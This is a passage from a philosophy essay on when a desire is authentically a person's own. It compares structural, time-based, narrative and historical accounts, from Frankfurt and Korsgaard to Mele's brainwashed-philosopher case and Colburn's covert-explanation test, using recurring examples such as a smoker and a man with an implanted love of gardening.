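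The historical condition also helps with a practical complaint. Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope, who study authenticity in people with mental disorders, point out that someone unsure which desires are hers gets little help from hearing that whatever she decides wholeheartedly will be authentic. Kristinsson makes the same complaint about Frankfurt, since people usually ask who they are when they are *not* wholehearted. Pugh and colleagues can at least suggest asking a patient with anorexia why she wants to stay thin, how long she has had the values behind this desire, and whether her other values and beliefs support them. They accept that the answers could show her desire to be authentic. But they have no easy answer for a patient with two coherent but radically opposed sets of values.

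### Whether anyone does the identifying

None of these accounts requires a persisting self. For Frankfurt, Watson, and Arpaly and Schroeder, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how her attitudes are related at a given time. Pugh and colleagues also require a history of intelligible changes, but such a history is only a kind of psychological continuity. A person's body and the causal links between her mental states are enough to determine which attitudes are hers. Someone who accepts the no-self view can therefore accept any of these accounts.

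But Frankfurt's talk of identification may seem to reintroduce a hidden self. If a person looks over her desires and identifies with some of them, we can ask what does the identifying. If it is only another desire, Watson's objection applies again, but if it stands apart from all her desires, it is the kind of self that Hume couldn't find.

Frankfurt's account of satisfaction describes a pattern in the smoker's mental states without mentioning anyone who surveys them. The smoker has a craving, a desire not to act on it, and no tendency to revise that desire. A decisive commitment is harder to describe this way because it sounds like something an agent makes. But a commitment is also an event with causes, and we don't have to suppose that a further self brought it about.

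Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, agrees that the word "self" doesn't name any single thing. He thinks it indicates that a thought or activity is directed at the person thinking or doing it, as when someone cuts *himself*. He also offers an explanation of why identification seems to involve an inner self. In the ordinary sense, to identify with someone is to imagine being that person, as when you watch a jogger drink and almost feel the cold water in your own throat. People can also imagine being just one part of themselves. Velleman borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a waiter whose movements are a little too quick and precise, as if he were only a machine for waiting on tables. Someone who identifies with her love for her parents, and not with her anger at them, may be doing something similar. If so, she is pretending to be only part of what she is, rather than finding the boundary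 of her self.

Velleman acknowledges that Frankfurt didn't mean the word in this ordinary sense. But Frankfurt's later work makes a claim about the self that goes beyond structure. He came to think that the concerns a person can't help having and can't help endorsing are essential to her. Frankfurt said that when Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter, the man he had been in a sense no longer exists.

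Velleman replies that the legend of Agamemnon would lose much of its power if the man who sacrificed his daughter didn't survive to be murdered by his wife. He thinks people in such cases lose their idea of who they are but continue to exist. For example, some conservative Christian students feel that a classroom discussion of same-sex marriage threatens their identities. If they changed their minds, they would have to rethink much of what they believe about themselves, and for a while they might not know what to think, but they would still exist. If Velleman is right, we can give up Frankfurt's claim about essential concerns and keep the rest of Frankfurt's account.

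### Is it healthy to be wholehearted?

Frankfurt regarded ambivalence as a disease of the will and wholeheartedness as the cure. A wholehearted person may still have a desire that conflicts with what she has decided, but it has been, in Frankfurt's phrase, "extruded entirely as an outlaw", and she no longer considers acting on it.

Velleman thinks this cure looks a lot like the illness of Sigmund Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who loved his father desperately and also hated him violently. He kept doing things and then undoing them, or thinking something and then contradicting it. He often thought about harm coming to his father, but insisted that these thoughts were not wishes and were entirely foreign to him. Freud concluded that the Rat Man became ill because he repressed his hatred, and that this repression kept the hatred from mixing with his love and becoming milder. On Velleman's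 reading, the Rat Man's mistake was to disown part of himself when he should have accepted that he both loved and hated his father.

Velleman concedes that the Rat Man hid the meaning of his hostile thoughts from himself, whereas Frankfurt recommends rejecting a desire consciously. The unwilling addict, for example, knows that he has a craving. Velleman still suspects that conscious rejection wouldn't have done the Rat Man much more good.

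Freud's interpretation of one patient is weak evidence for this, but Velleman's argument doesn't depend on it. He thinks it is common sense that anger at someone we love does less harm when we let it mix with our other feelings about them. That is plausible, but it is much less plausible that a smoker would be healthier for accepting her craving for cigarettes as an expression of who she is. So the objection seems to show only that disowning a desire is sometimes a mistake.

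Gunnarsson (2014), in *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation*, goes further than most of Frankfurt's critics. He starts from the film *Donnie Brasco*, about an FBI agent who infiltrates the Mafia and grows fond of the criminals he is supposed to betray. Gunnarsson imagines that Brasco would genuinely like to live both as an agent and as a criminal, and can't decide which life is better or even judge them equally good. He could respond in various ways:

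- He could choose one life and stop caring about the attractions of the other, which is what Frankfurt often seems to recommend.
- He could look for a compromise, such as a life that has some of the excitement of crime but is mostly on the side of justice.
- He could choose one life, or a compromise, and regret what he is giving up.
- He could live both lives separately and stop comparing them.
- He could live both lives separately and keep trying, without success, to decide between them.

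Gunnarsson argues that the last response is sometimes the only way for a person to be true to himself, though he doesn't claim that it is moral or rational. Someone might object that a person who is a policeman in Berlin during the week and a criminal in New York at weekends is true to nobody. But both lives matter to Brasco more than almost anything else, and it would be odd to say that neither of his desires is his own just because he can't choose between them.

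Frankfurt's account seems to have this odd implication because it requires a person to be wholehearted. Pugh and colleagues would tell Brasco to decide which life has more value in light of his other attitudes, which he can't do. If we extend Arpaly and Schroeder's account to authenticity, we can say that both desires are largely his own, though less fully than if they didn't conflict. Cases of ambivalence therefore count against requiring complete coherence, but not against the idea that fit matters.

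### The implanted desire that fits

The man who wakes up wanting to garden because someone tampered with his brain raises the opposite problem. His new desire fits the rest of his attitudes perfectly, so if fit is enough, the desire is authentic as soon as he has thought it over and endorsed it.

Frankfurt accepted consequences of this kind. He thought that how people came to want something doesn't affect their responsibility if they wholeheartedly stand behind wanting it. The man's desire can also be separated from the way he acquired it. Whoever altered his brain without asking wronged him, but someone can wrong you by giving you something you go on to make your own. If a fever had caused the same desire, he might have thought himself lucky.

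History also matters on Pugh and colleagues' account. They think a change produced directly in someone's brain can be intelligible to her if her own values led her to agree to the treatment. The gardener didn't agree to any change, but he probably passes their test because his love of the outdoors explains why gardening appeals to him, and the rest of his character developed in the ordinary way. He would fail it if someone had replaced all his values overnight with a new, coherent set. On a purely structural account, his desires would still be as authentic as anyone else's, which is one of the main reasons some philosophers think a desire's origin matters in its own right.

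### Verdicts on the four test desires

The smoker closely resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The smoker is disgusted by the craving and does not want to act on it, so on Frankfurt's account it is alien. Watson would point out that the craving persists whatever the smoker thinks is good, and for Pugh and colleagues it conflicts with values that fit together well. On the whole-self account, the craving is the smoker's own only to a small degree. It is deep because it has shaped the smoker's days for years, but it conflicts with something at least as deep, the fear of dying while the children are young.

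The cellist's love of music is authentic on all of these accounts. She thinks music is worth her time, wants to go on loving it, and has built part of her life around it. It makes no difference that she would never have cared about it if she had gone to another school. Her desire to play might not have been her own at twelve, when she practised only because her teachers made her.

The desire to garden is authentic too, though there is some doubt about this on Pugh and colleagues' account. On the whole-self account, it may be only weakly the man's own on the first morning, because it hasn't yet influenced much of what he thinks and does. After a few seasons of growing vegetables, it would be more fully his.

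The man who wants a wristwatch is the hardest case, because he has never thought about his desire. Like the wanton, he has no second-order volition about it, so on Frankfurt's account the desire isn't yet his own. But he doesn't reject it either, so it would be misleading to class it with the unwilling addict's craving. For Watson and for Pugh and colleagues, whether the desire is his own would depend on whether he thinks an expensive watch is worth having, and he may have no opinion.

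The whole-self account can give a partial answer even before he reflects. If he has always admired fine machinery, the desire may already be well integrated. If he is normally careful with money and doesn't much care what he wears, it probably isn't. On Frankfurt's account, by contrast, the desire would become his own if he thought about it one evening and wholeheartedly approved, even if he approved only because of what he had watched over the past year.

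## The view that an agent must hold together over time

Suppose a man decides on Monday to become a monk. He has thought about it, wholeheartedly approves, and has no conflicting desires. On Tuesday he decides just as wholeheartedly to get rich by trading shares, and on Wednesday to go to sea. If each change takes him by surprise, Frankfurt's account seems to count all three desires as his own. But it is hard to believe that all three express his point of view, because he doesn't seem to have one yet.

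Cases like this are the best reason to think that authenticity needs some unity over time. Another is that many desires are about stretches of time. The smoker's wish to quit is about next week and next year, and it would be pointless if today's decision had no authority over what the smoker does then. An account based only on how a person's current attitudes fit together leaves this out.

None of this clearly requires a persisting self. It may be enough that a person has to act, makes plans, or understands her life as a story.

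### One body and one life to lead

Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) is a reply to Parfit. She supposes he has shown that no deep fact makes me the same subject of experiences as whoever will occupy my body in the future, but argues that I still have practical reasons to regard myself as the same agent as that person.

Korsgaard begins with why an agent must be unified at a single moment. When surgeons cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of a patient's brain, the halves can work separately. One such man reached for his wife to hug her, while his other hand shoved her away. If the halves keep sending contradictory orders, neither order gets carried out, so the conflict has to be resolved. Korsgaard thinks everyone with conflicting desires is in the same position, because each person has only one body to act with.

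Korsgaard adds that when people deliberate, it is as if something over and above their desires chooses between them. They don't just wait to see which desire wins. Someone may decide that a desire's strength is a reason to act on it, but that is different from being overpowered by the desire. To choose for reasons, she must have a principle, or at least a way of choosing, that she regards as expressing herself. Korsgaard holds that identifying with such a principle unifies the person.

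Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that people lead one life because they are one person. A lasting body isn't enough to make someone one agent over time, since one body could house a series of agents, each unified for an instant. But most of the things people care about, such as a career or a friendship, take time, and even someone who exercises for the sake of their health assumes they have a future.

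Korsgaard argues that a sceptic who asks why today's self should cooperate with next year's is assuming that today's self already has reasons that don't involve the future. A medical student who gets up early to study is acting as someone who is going to be a doctor. If she didn't identify with that future, she wouldn't be a medical student now in the sense that gives her a reason to get up. Even the most trivial action takes some time, so Korsgaard thinks it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to exist only in the present.

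Parfit liked to compare a person to a nation, which consists only in its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Korsgaard thinks a state is a better comparison. People with a common history may be a nation whether or not they organize themselves, but they become a state only by adopting a way to settle conflicts and giving some decisions authority. Hume's comparison of the mind to a republic left open which desires count as its citizens. Korsgaard's comparison suggests that they are the desires that the person's way of choosing admits.

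Korsgaard thinks a belief that someone has worked out for herself is more truly her own than one she has held since childhood without examining it. For Parfit, both help to connect the stages of her life in the same way. Korsgaard also thinks that people can change drastically and keep their identity in the sense that matters to them, provided they bring the change about. A coward who sincerely wants to be brave could use medication instead of years of practice and still keep his identity in this sense, but he would lose the continuity that matters if wholly external forces changed him. She doesn't try to settle what happens to people whom tragedy or trauma transforms.

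Having only one body to act with forces the smoker to settle the conflict, but it doesn't determine which desire should win or which one is the smoker's own, since the body is the same whether the smoker walks into the tobacconist's or past it. Korsgaard needs her principle of choice to determine that, and Kristinsson's case of the gay teenager challenges it. The teenager deliberates carefully and identifies with a principle by which his attractions are wrong. That principle unifies him as an agent, but it doesn't seem to represent him.

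Pomona College's *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999), a set of course notes, raises the different worry that the practical point of view may presuppose conclusions from outside it. For example, a woman who pays into a pension seems to need to believe that she will be there to draw it. I think Korsgaard can accept this, because the belief need not be about a persisting self. The woman needs to expect that her body and enough of her memories and intentions will last, which Parfit never denied.

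### Plans and the authority of desires

Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, also thinks acting over time is central to being an agent. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he identifies three core features of human agency: people reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as lasting through activities they begin, develop and complete. He uses the connection between these features to answer Watson's objection to Frankfurt.

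Bratman agrees with Watson that a desire has no special authority just because it is about another desire. But he thinks that some attitudes have a better claim to represent the agent because they help to make her one agent over time. Reductionists such as Parfit say that psychological links between the stages of a person's life hold it together. A desire can provide such a link just by lasting. A plan does more, because it refers forward to the intention that will complete it, and that intention refers back to the plan. So on his view, a policy about how much weight to give a desire in deliberation represents the agent if none of her other policies conflicts with it.

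For example, suppose Ana works in an office and studies law in the evenings. She wants to qualify as a lawyer and also to go for drinks with her colleagues after work. She is ashamed of neither desire, so asking which one she disowns wouldn't help. In September she adopts the policy that an invitation is not a reason to miss class unless a friend is in trouble.

On a Tuesday evening in November, she would rather go to the pub. If the stronger desire had authority, she should go. But her policy settles how much the invitation counts, and it links her both to her decision to enrol and to the exams she will sit in June. If she goes to the pub anyway, she acts against her own standpoint. On Saturday she has no class, and acting on the same desire for company expresses her standpoint.

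So Bratman's account explains what authority a desire has in a particular choice, rather than permanently sorting desires into authentic and alien ones. If the unwilling addict's policy is to give his craving no weight in any choice, the craving is the extreme case, because it never has authority.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, says that people can change their plans and still govern themselves. If Ana switched from criminal law to the law of civil wrongs, her larger plan to get a degree would still connect the years. If she learned something that gave her conclusive reason to switch, carrying on as before would be stubborn. Some ways of sticking to a plan also don't count as self-governance. Ulysses tied himself to the mast, which kept him from following the song of the sirens, but he wasn't governing himself while they sang. A smoker who gets a friend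 to lock up the cigarettes may be in the same position.

The hardest case for Bratman comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, who described a young man choosing between staying with his mother and joining the Free French to fight the Nazis. He can't rank the two. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each time he is guided by something he really values, so he governs himself at each moment. But Bratman thinks he governs himself over time less fully than if he had kept to his first decision.

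One might wonder why, since he has no decisive reason to stay. Bratman's first argument is that plans exist to settle practical questions and connect what we do over time. He admits that this isn't conclusive, because plans may need to do this only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favour them. He relies more on a comparison with people acting together. If two people paint a house together, each intends to do it partly by way of the other's intention, and their more detailed plans have to fit together. Similarly, in September Ana intends to pass her exams by way of an intention she will have in June, and in June she builds on her earlier plan. Bratman doesn't think of this as a bargain between two selves, because the Ana of September won't be around in June to respond if her later self breaks the deal.

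This may explain why people value keeping to their decisions, but it doesn't show that the young man's desires are any less his own. He wants to protect his mother and he wants to fight, and both desires would seem to be his however often he changed his mind. He does lack a kind of autonomy. The man who wants to be a monk on Monday and a trader on Tuesday is worse off, because he has no lasting concern behind any of his decisions. I suspect authenticity usually needs some lasting concerns, but not a settled plan for acting on them.

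### Which traits belong to a person

Many philosophers think that a story connects the parts of a life. The American philosopher Marya Schechtman gave the best-known version of this view in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). She distinguished two questions about identity. The first is the question of numerical identity, which Parfit asked about his divided patient. The second is which actions, experiences, desires and traits belong to a person and make her who she is. A teenager in an identity crisis is asking the second question, and confirming that she is the same person as the child in old photographs won't answer it.

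Schechtman answers that a trait belongs to a person to the extent that it has a place in her narrative identity. The person need not have written her life story down or even told it to herself. The story shows mainly in how she experiences things, as when someone who grew up poor can't quite enjoy an expensive meal. But Schechtman requires that the person be able to explain parts of the story when others ask, and that the story basically agree with the facts, so a man who thinks he led the French at Waterloo doesn't acquire Napoleon's past by believing it.

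The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger has a related account, in which a person is authentic if she has an accurate and coherent story about herself that depicts a well-defined person. Whether she is well-defined depends on how she lives as well as what she tells herself. If a man has only ever done what his parents expected, it isn't clear what he would have done given the choice, so he can't say much about who he is, even if he is honest. But a woman can lie to other people about herself and still be authentic, provided she knows why she is lying.

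A story can make sense of conflicting desires. Imagine a woman who wants to see her father and also wants never to hear from him again. He left when she was nine but wrote to her every birthday. Once we know this, neither desire is puzzling, and we don't need to decide which is really hers. She can understand herself without first becoming wholehearted, which is an advantage of this view over Frankfurt's account.

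Stories can also connect desires a person has at different times. A prosecutor who wanted long sentences ten years ago might now want to defend prisoners because he discovered that he had helped convict an innocent man. His old and new desires conflict, but he cared about justice before, and the same concern led him to change sides.

But stories make alien desires intelligible too. Jack can explain exactly why he wants to bark at neckties, and the urge has a rather important place in the story of his life, yet it is still alien to him. So a place in the story is not enough to make a desire his own.

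A defender of the narrative view can reply that, in Jack's story, the urge is something that happened to him rather than something he wants for reasons of his own. This seems right, but it means the story distinguishes authentic from alien desires only by relying on a further distinction between what a person does and what happens to her. Korsgaard's idea of authorship is one attempt to explain that distinction, and narrative accounts probably need something like it.

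### What has to last

Neither Korsgaard's account nor Bratman's requires a persisting self, and Korsgaard's doesn't even require the same body to last. She considers a society that Thomas Nagel imagined, in which people over thirty are replicated in new matter once a year. If someone there could still carry out plans and keep up relationships, Korsgaard would count that series of bodies as one person.

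But a deliberating agent still thinks as if there were something over and above her desires, and a critic might call this a useful fiction. Korsgaard objects that it is an illusion only if the scientist's point of view takes priority over the agent's, which is what's in dispute. People can't decide what to do without regarding themselves as choosing. Someone who follows Vasubandhu could say that "I chose" is conventionally true, much as "the pot exists" is. Either way, Korsgaard's argument doesn't require the chooser to be a separate thing.

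Bratman explains self-governance using only plans, policies and the relations between them, to avoid relying on a "little person in the head". But Ana's plan is that *she* will sit the exams, and if plans must refer to the same person, it seems circular to use them to explain what makes someone the same person.

Reductionists can answer by describing plans more cautiously. As the case of Parfit's divided patient suggests, an intention to quit smoking can be carried out by a successor who inherits it in the right way, even if that successor isn't the very same person. Ordinary people have exactly one such successor, so they have no reason to notice the difference when they say "I will".

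Narrative accounts are harder to classify because a story is about a character. Dennett treats that character as an abstraction. Schechtman thinks that having the right kind of story makes someone a person, so she wouldn't call the person a fiction. But she doesn't require anything to stay unchanged throughout the story either. All of these accounts need a living human being, or something like one, whose states at different times depend on one another.

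### Strawson's life without a story

The philosopher Galen Strawson rejected the narrative view in *Against Narrativity* (2004). He denied both the psychological claim that people naturally experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they ought to. As his main evidence, he reported that he had no sense of his own life as a story and not much interest in his past.

Strawson knew that he was the same human being as the boy in his memories. But when he thought of himself as an inner self, he didn't feel that *this* self had been there in his childhood or would be there in old age. He called people like himself Episodic and people who do feel this continuity Diachronic. He thought that both kinds can live well, and that people who keep telling their own story are likely to falsify it.

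Strawson reports that he doesn't experience his life as a story. One person's report doesn't show how common this is, but if he is right about his own mind, it refutes the claim that everyone experiences life that way. It would also be strange to conclude that none of his desires are his own. His desire to write his article, for example, was presumably as much his own as any philosopher's desire to write one.

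Defenders of the narrative view often reply that a person's narrative can be implicit. If Strawson goes into the kitchen, he can say that he came to make coffee, and this already relates what he is doing to what came before and what will come next. Strawson anticipated this reply and said that if making coffee counts as having a narrative, the claim that everyone has one is trivial.

I think Strawson was right about this, but the trivial claim is close to what Bratman needs. Strawson could keep appointments and finish essays, so his plans connected his days whether or not he felt that his inner self lasted from one to the next. His objection therefore seriously weakens accounts that require a felt life story but has little effect on Bratman's or Korsgaard's.

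### Conversions and welcome surprises

According to the New Testament, Paul was travelling to Damascus to arrest Christians when a vision converted him to their faith. If authenticity requires continuity with earlier plans, his new faith looks alien, even though he built the rest of his life around it.

Bratman can say that Paul dropped his plan because he thought he had conclusive reason to, and that new plans soon replaced it. Korsgaard allows that people can keep their identity through drastic changes if these result from reactions they are responsible for, and perhaps Paul's response to the vision was one. On a narrative account, the break can be the centre of the story, as it often is when converts tell theirs.

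But converts usually arrive at this story later. In the first few days, Paul may not have been able to explain what had happened to him. It would be odd to say that his faith was not yet his own, and odder to say that it was his own because of a story he would tell ten years later. A better view is that a desire can gradually become more fully a person's own as it connects with more of her life.

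Authenticity may require some continuity in a person's life without requiring every authentic desire to continue something earlier. Suppose a woman who has always feared water finds one summer that she wants to swim. She is delighted, but has no idea why she changed. The desire still seems to be hers, even though her life story doesn't make it intelligible. A story can include surprises, but adding "and then I wanted to swim" only records the desire without explaining it.

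### False stories and missing authors

A story can also be coherent but false. *Analysing Authenticity* (Mogomotsi, 2020) describes Themba, a 25-year-old gay man from a conservative Christian and Xhosa background who has convinced himself that he is heterosexual. His relatives keep telling him to find a wife, and he acts the part they expect. His story may be coherent, but his attraction to men never goes away.

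Mogomotsi's solution is to require that the facts support the story, as Schechtman and Leuenberger also do in their own ways. These could be ordinary facts, such as whom Themba finds attractive and what he is afraid of. They rule out his present story but leave him some choice about how to tell a better one. If the story instead had to be accurate about which desires are really his, it would be redundant, because those desires would have been his before he told it.

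Other stories go wrong in ways that are harder to check. White (2015), in *Autonomy and Authenticity as Ideals of Agency*, discusses Mr. Stevens, an English butler who has given his life to serving Lord Darlington, missing his father's death and a possible love because of his devotion to the work. Darlington's involvement with the Nazis has since become better known, but Stevens insists that Darlington was a great man. White defines autonomy as acting in accordance with one's practical identity, and authenticity as taking ownership of that identity and responsibility for it. On these definitions, Stevens looks largely autonomous, since he acts as a loyal butler would. His authenticity is doubtful because he has always deferred to his employer about what a good life is, so getting the dates and events right wouldn't be enough to correct his story.

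A deeper problem is that a story needs an author, and if telling the story creates the self, it is hard to see who tells it. The easiest reply is that the human being tells it. Children learn to talk about what they did yesterday with a lot of help from their parents, and they don't need a finished identity before they start. The view is circular only if the author has to be the self that the story produces.

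But an author also has to choose what to include, which requires some sense of what matters to her. So it seems some concerns must already be hers. One could say that she begins with whatever concerns she happens to have and gradually revises them. I think this is plausible, but it implies that the story organizes and corrects what is hers and doesn't make it hers in the first place.

Bernard Williams had a similar doubt about Alasdair MacIntyre's view that a human life has the unity of a story. As Mogomotsi reports, Williams thought that if we can already understand who someone is from an ordinary explanation of his life, calling it a narrative may add nothing. Williams also pointed out that people in the middle of their lives can't see them as wholes. Mogomotsi answers this second doubt by extending the story to the goal the person now pursues. Themba doesn't have to know how his life will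 actually end to see that he is not living as himself. This seems a good answer to the second doubt, but it leaves the first unanswered.

### How the four desires fare

The need to act as one agent doesn't settle whether the smoker's craving is alien, since one agent can either smoke or abstain. On Bratman's account, the craving has no authority if the smoker has a policy of giving it no weight, even on days when the smoker gives in. It is less clear that someone who resolves to quit every January and drops the idea by February has such a policy. On the narrative view, the craving is part of the smoker's story, but the smoker may describe it as an affliction.

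The cellist's love of music is authentic on all three accounts. She has kept it up for years, makes plans around it, and knows how it began. Leuenberger might have doubted this when she was a schoolgirl doing only what her teachers required, but by thirty she has shown that she keeps playing when nobody makes her.

When the sleeping man wakes up wanting to garden, the desire isn't part of any plan he already had. For Korsgaard, it matters that someone else made the change, though she allows that a desire that has simply arisen in a person becomes more authentically her own if she endorses it on reflection. On Bratman's account, the desire gains authority once the man adopts plans that give it weight, for instance by ordering seeds in January for beds he will dig in March. The narrative view gives a less expected result, because he probably tells himself, falsely, that he has come round to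 gardening at last. His story can't be accurate until he learns what happened that night, and learning it might make him like gardening less.

The man who wants a wristwatch has wanted it for months, but he has never examined the desire, so in Korsgaard's terms this is the least interesting kind of continuity. The desire is not yet part of a policy or a story about himself. If he starts saving money every month and treats the watch as a reason to skip holidays, the desire gains authority on Bratman's account. He may also begin to tell people that he has always loved fine watches. His viewing history from before the app started showing him watches would prove this false, but that wouldn't undo his savings plan.

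## The view that a desire's origin decides

Philosophers who hold a historical account think the way a desire arose can make it alien, even if it now fits everything else the person wants and plans. For example, a man who saves every month for a watch gives that desire authority over his other choices, but on this view it could still be alien because of how he came to have it.

### Ann and Beth

The best-known argument for this view comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In Mele's example, Ann is a very productive philosopher and Beth is a less productive one. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has brainwashers give Beth Ann's values overnight, without her knowledge. In Mele's description, quoted in Talbert's *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009), Beth reflects on her preferences, finds that they fully support a life of philosophical work, and embraces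 that life wholeheartedly. Mele thinks that Beth only appears to govern herself, because the dean's team imposed her values on her, whereas Ann acquired hers "under her own steam".

Ann's and Beth's present attitudes match in every respect that matters to a purely structural account, so any such account implies that either both women's devotion to philosophy is authentic or neither's is. If Ann's devotion is authentic and Beth's is not, every purely structural account is false. Adding another structural condition wouldn't help, because Beth would meet it whenever Ann did.

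The pair doesn't show what was wrong with Beth's history, or whether a good history would be enough to make a desire authentic. Nor is it an objection to mixed accounts such as that of Pugh and colleagues, which already requires a history of intelligible changes that Beth's values lack.

The argument also needs the premise that the two women differ, and Weimer (2009) describes in *Beyond History* two replies from defenders of structural accounts. Frankfurt denied that the women differ, as one would expect from his view of implanted desires. The philosopher David Shoemaker instead suggested that victims of mind control can't reflect critically on their implanted motives, as other people can on theirs. Weimer answers that a manipulator can leave this ability intact and make the implanted values so central that the victim uses them to judge everything else but seldom judges the values themselves,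 as happens to Beth.

Talbert sides with Frankfurt, at least about blame. Suppose Beth's new zeal leads her to injure Ann deliberately to hold back Ann's research. If we tell Ann not to blame Beth, we are asking Ann to regard the injury as she would a mauling by a wild animal. Talbert adds that it is hard to believe Beth could go on for ten years without deserving praise or blame for anything. But if she will become responsible at some point, it is unclear what she still lacks, since she already has an adult's understanding and emotions.

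The first of these arguments doesn't settle whether Beth's zeal is authentic, since Scanlon's example of the altered man suggests that people can be open to criticism for attitudes that are not fully their own. The second is harder to dismiss. Beth would be assessing her values by standards that the brainwashers gave her. A historical theorist might reply that she gradually makes those values her own by living with them, but it isn't obvious why ten years of assessing them this way would make them more her own than one morning would.

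### Which causes are the bad ones

Beth's values came from outside her, but so did nearly everything anyone wants. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, rejects several simple tests of origin. Hearing Handel's music makes him want to hear more of it, and there is nothing wrong with that. Counting only other people as bad causes doesn't help. A friend might lend him a CD hoping to get him hooked on Handel, and his new taste would be all right, while an addiction he picked up with nobody's help would not be.

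People also don't have to know where their desires come from. Someone may wake up wanting to climb Ben Nevis, a Scottish mountain, because of a photograph he saw days ago and has forgotten. Colburn thinks that climbing it could still make his life go better. This is a good reply to the worry that historical accounts condemn every desire with a hidden cause, but these accounts then have to say which causes are harmful. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, defines authentic values as ones whose causal history is free of coercion and manipulation. That seems right but incomplete, because we still need to know what makes an influence manipulative.

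Mele's own condition is more specific. As Weimer explains it, a person is, roughly, compelled to have a value if she came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and if she is practically unable to shed it as a result. She is practically unable to shed a value when nothing she can bring about would rid her of it and nothing else is going to. Beth meets both parts of the condition. If a colleague had instead talked her into working harder, he would not have bypassed her judgement.

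### Could she live with how it arose?

The American philosopher John Christman makes more of what the person herself would think. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the fact that nobody is self-made and asks which of the desires we find ourselves with can still count as expressions of self-government. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which come to this:

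- The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman later revised his test to focus on the present instead of the past. We imagine the person reflecting on her desire now, knowing how it arose and with nothing distorting her reflection. The desire fails the test if she would be alienated from it, which means feeling and judging that it can't belong to any account of her life that she could accept, not just disliking it.

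A hypothetical surgeon, Nadia, reads her late mother's letters and discovers that her parents planned her career. They praised her whenever she played at being a doctor and pretended not to notice her drawings. Nadia might be furious with them and still regard surgery as the work she wants to do, in which case her desire to do it is authentic. Or she might no longer be able to operate without feeling that she is carrying out somebody else's plan, and be unable to accept a life spent doing so, in which case the desire is alien. The same childhood could lead to either result, and Christman would welcome this. He claims that for any process that is supposed to undermine autonomy, he can imagine someone who would autonomously want it to shape her choices.

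The revised test needs someone who can reflect at a single moment, and a life story for her to fit the desire into. Neither requires a persisting self, so a reductionist can use the test. It is less clear that a committed Buddhist can. The follower in the discourse on not-self becomes estranged from all his volitions. If that counts as alienation, none of his desires is authentic, including his desire to help other people. Christman could reply that the follower no longer thinks of this desire as "mine" but doesn't find it unacceptable either. A no-self theorist therefore has to take alienation to mean rejecting a desire, not merely ceasing to identify with it.

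A more serious difficulty is that the revised test may not separate Ann from Beth. Weimer points out that a person's present attitudes determine how she would respond to learning about her past. Suppose Ann values philosophy so much that she would be grateful to learn that somebody had implanted her values. Beth has the same values, so she would be grateful too, and her devotion to philosophy would pass the test. The test takes history into account, but Beth would be judging her history by the values that the brainwashers gave her.

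### Desires that depend on a secret

Colburn's test is about explanations. He calls the explanation of a desire covert if it is necessarily hidden from the person who has the desire, and he calls a desire inauthentic if its explanation is covert. More exactly, Colburn requires three things:

- Some set of true claims, together with general laws such as those of psychology, necessitates the desire.
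- The person doesn't believe that set of claims.
- She couldn't come to believe it while it was still the explanation of her desire.

Colburn's main illustration is an old story about a cinema in New Jersey that flashed advertisements for ice cream on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice. The market researcher behind the story later admitted he had faked the evidence, but suppose the advertisements worked on Tom, who wants an ice cream in the interval. Someone then tells him about them. Colburn thinks one of three things must happen. Tom may find that he doesn't want ice cream after all. He may still want it and give independent reasons, such as that it is a hot evening, in which case the advertisements were probably not the real explanation for his desire. Or he may be unable to get rid of the desire and come to see it as an unwanted craving. The desire to climb Ben Nevis is different,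 because it could easily survive the news about the photograph.

Colburn also tries to explain why secrecy matters. If a man says he is learning the piano because piano music is valuable, an ideally informed observer would normally give the same explanation. We rely on this agreement when we give people's own views so much weight in deciding what is good for them. If the explanation of his desire is covert, his answer differs from the observer's, and he has become "opaque" to himself. This account gives a reason to care about historical conditions, which a bare list of them does not.

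The test also applies to a kind of desire that no manipulator produces. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which people unknowingly scale down to match what is available. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they were sour. Colburn describes a woman who works for a sexist company, stops hoping to run it, and sincerely prefers a less powerful job. Suppose she believes that she simply doesn't like responsibility, but would want the top job again if she saw what had put her off it. Then her preference depends on her hiding its cause from herself.

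But she might instead say that the company will never promote her, so she would rather put her energy into her own team. People often adjust their ambitions like this, and Colburn thinks it is generally harmless to authenticity. The company would still be treating her unjustly, but that is a separate issue from whether her desire is authentic.

A no-self theorist can use Colburn's test unchanged, because it needs only facts about causes and a person who has beliefs about those causes. Colburn thinks appeals to a "true self" don't help. If a person's authentic desires make up her true self, we can't use the true self to find out which desires are authentic. If her true self exists before any of those desires, we still need an account of what it is, how we could know about it, and why it has any authority.

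### An alien cause and a change of character

The philosopher Jesper Ahlin Marceta has proposed a test for use in medicine, on which a desire is inauthentic if it has an alien cause and also departs from the person's practical identity, the values she has been living by. Suppose a brain tumour makes a cautious accountant want to bet his savings on horses. Both conditions hold, so there is good reason to think that the desire isn't really his. The tumour alone wouldn't show this if he had always loved betting. A change in his character wouldn't show it either if he had no tumour and had started betting after a divorce, since people's characters do change.

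This is sensible advice for a doctor, who has to decide whether a patient's surprising choice is a symptom. But "alien cause" can't just mean a cause that produces alien desires, or the test would be circular. Someone has to list the alien causes. Tumours and secret drugging are plausible examples, but a critic will want to know what makes them alien apart from our existing opinion of their effects. Colburn calls the general danger gerrymandering, meaning that we draw the boundary to include only the desires we already approve of.

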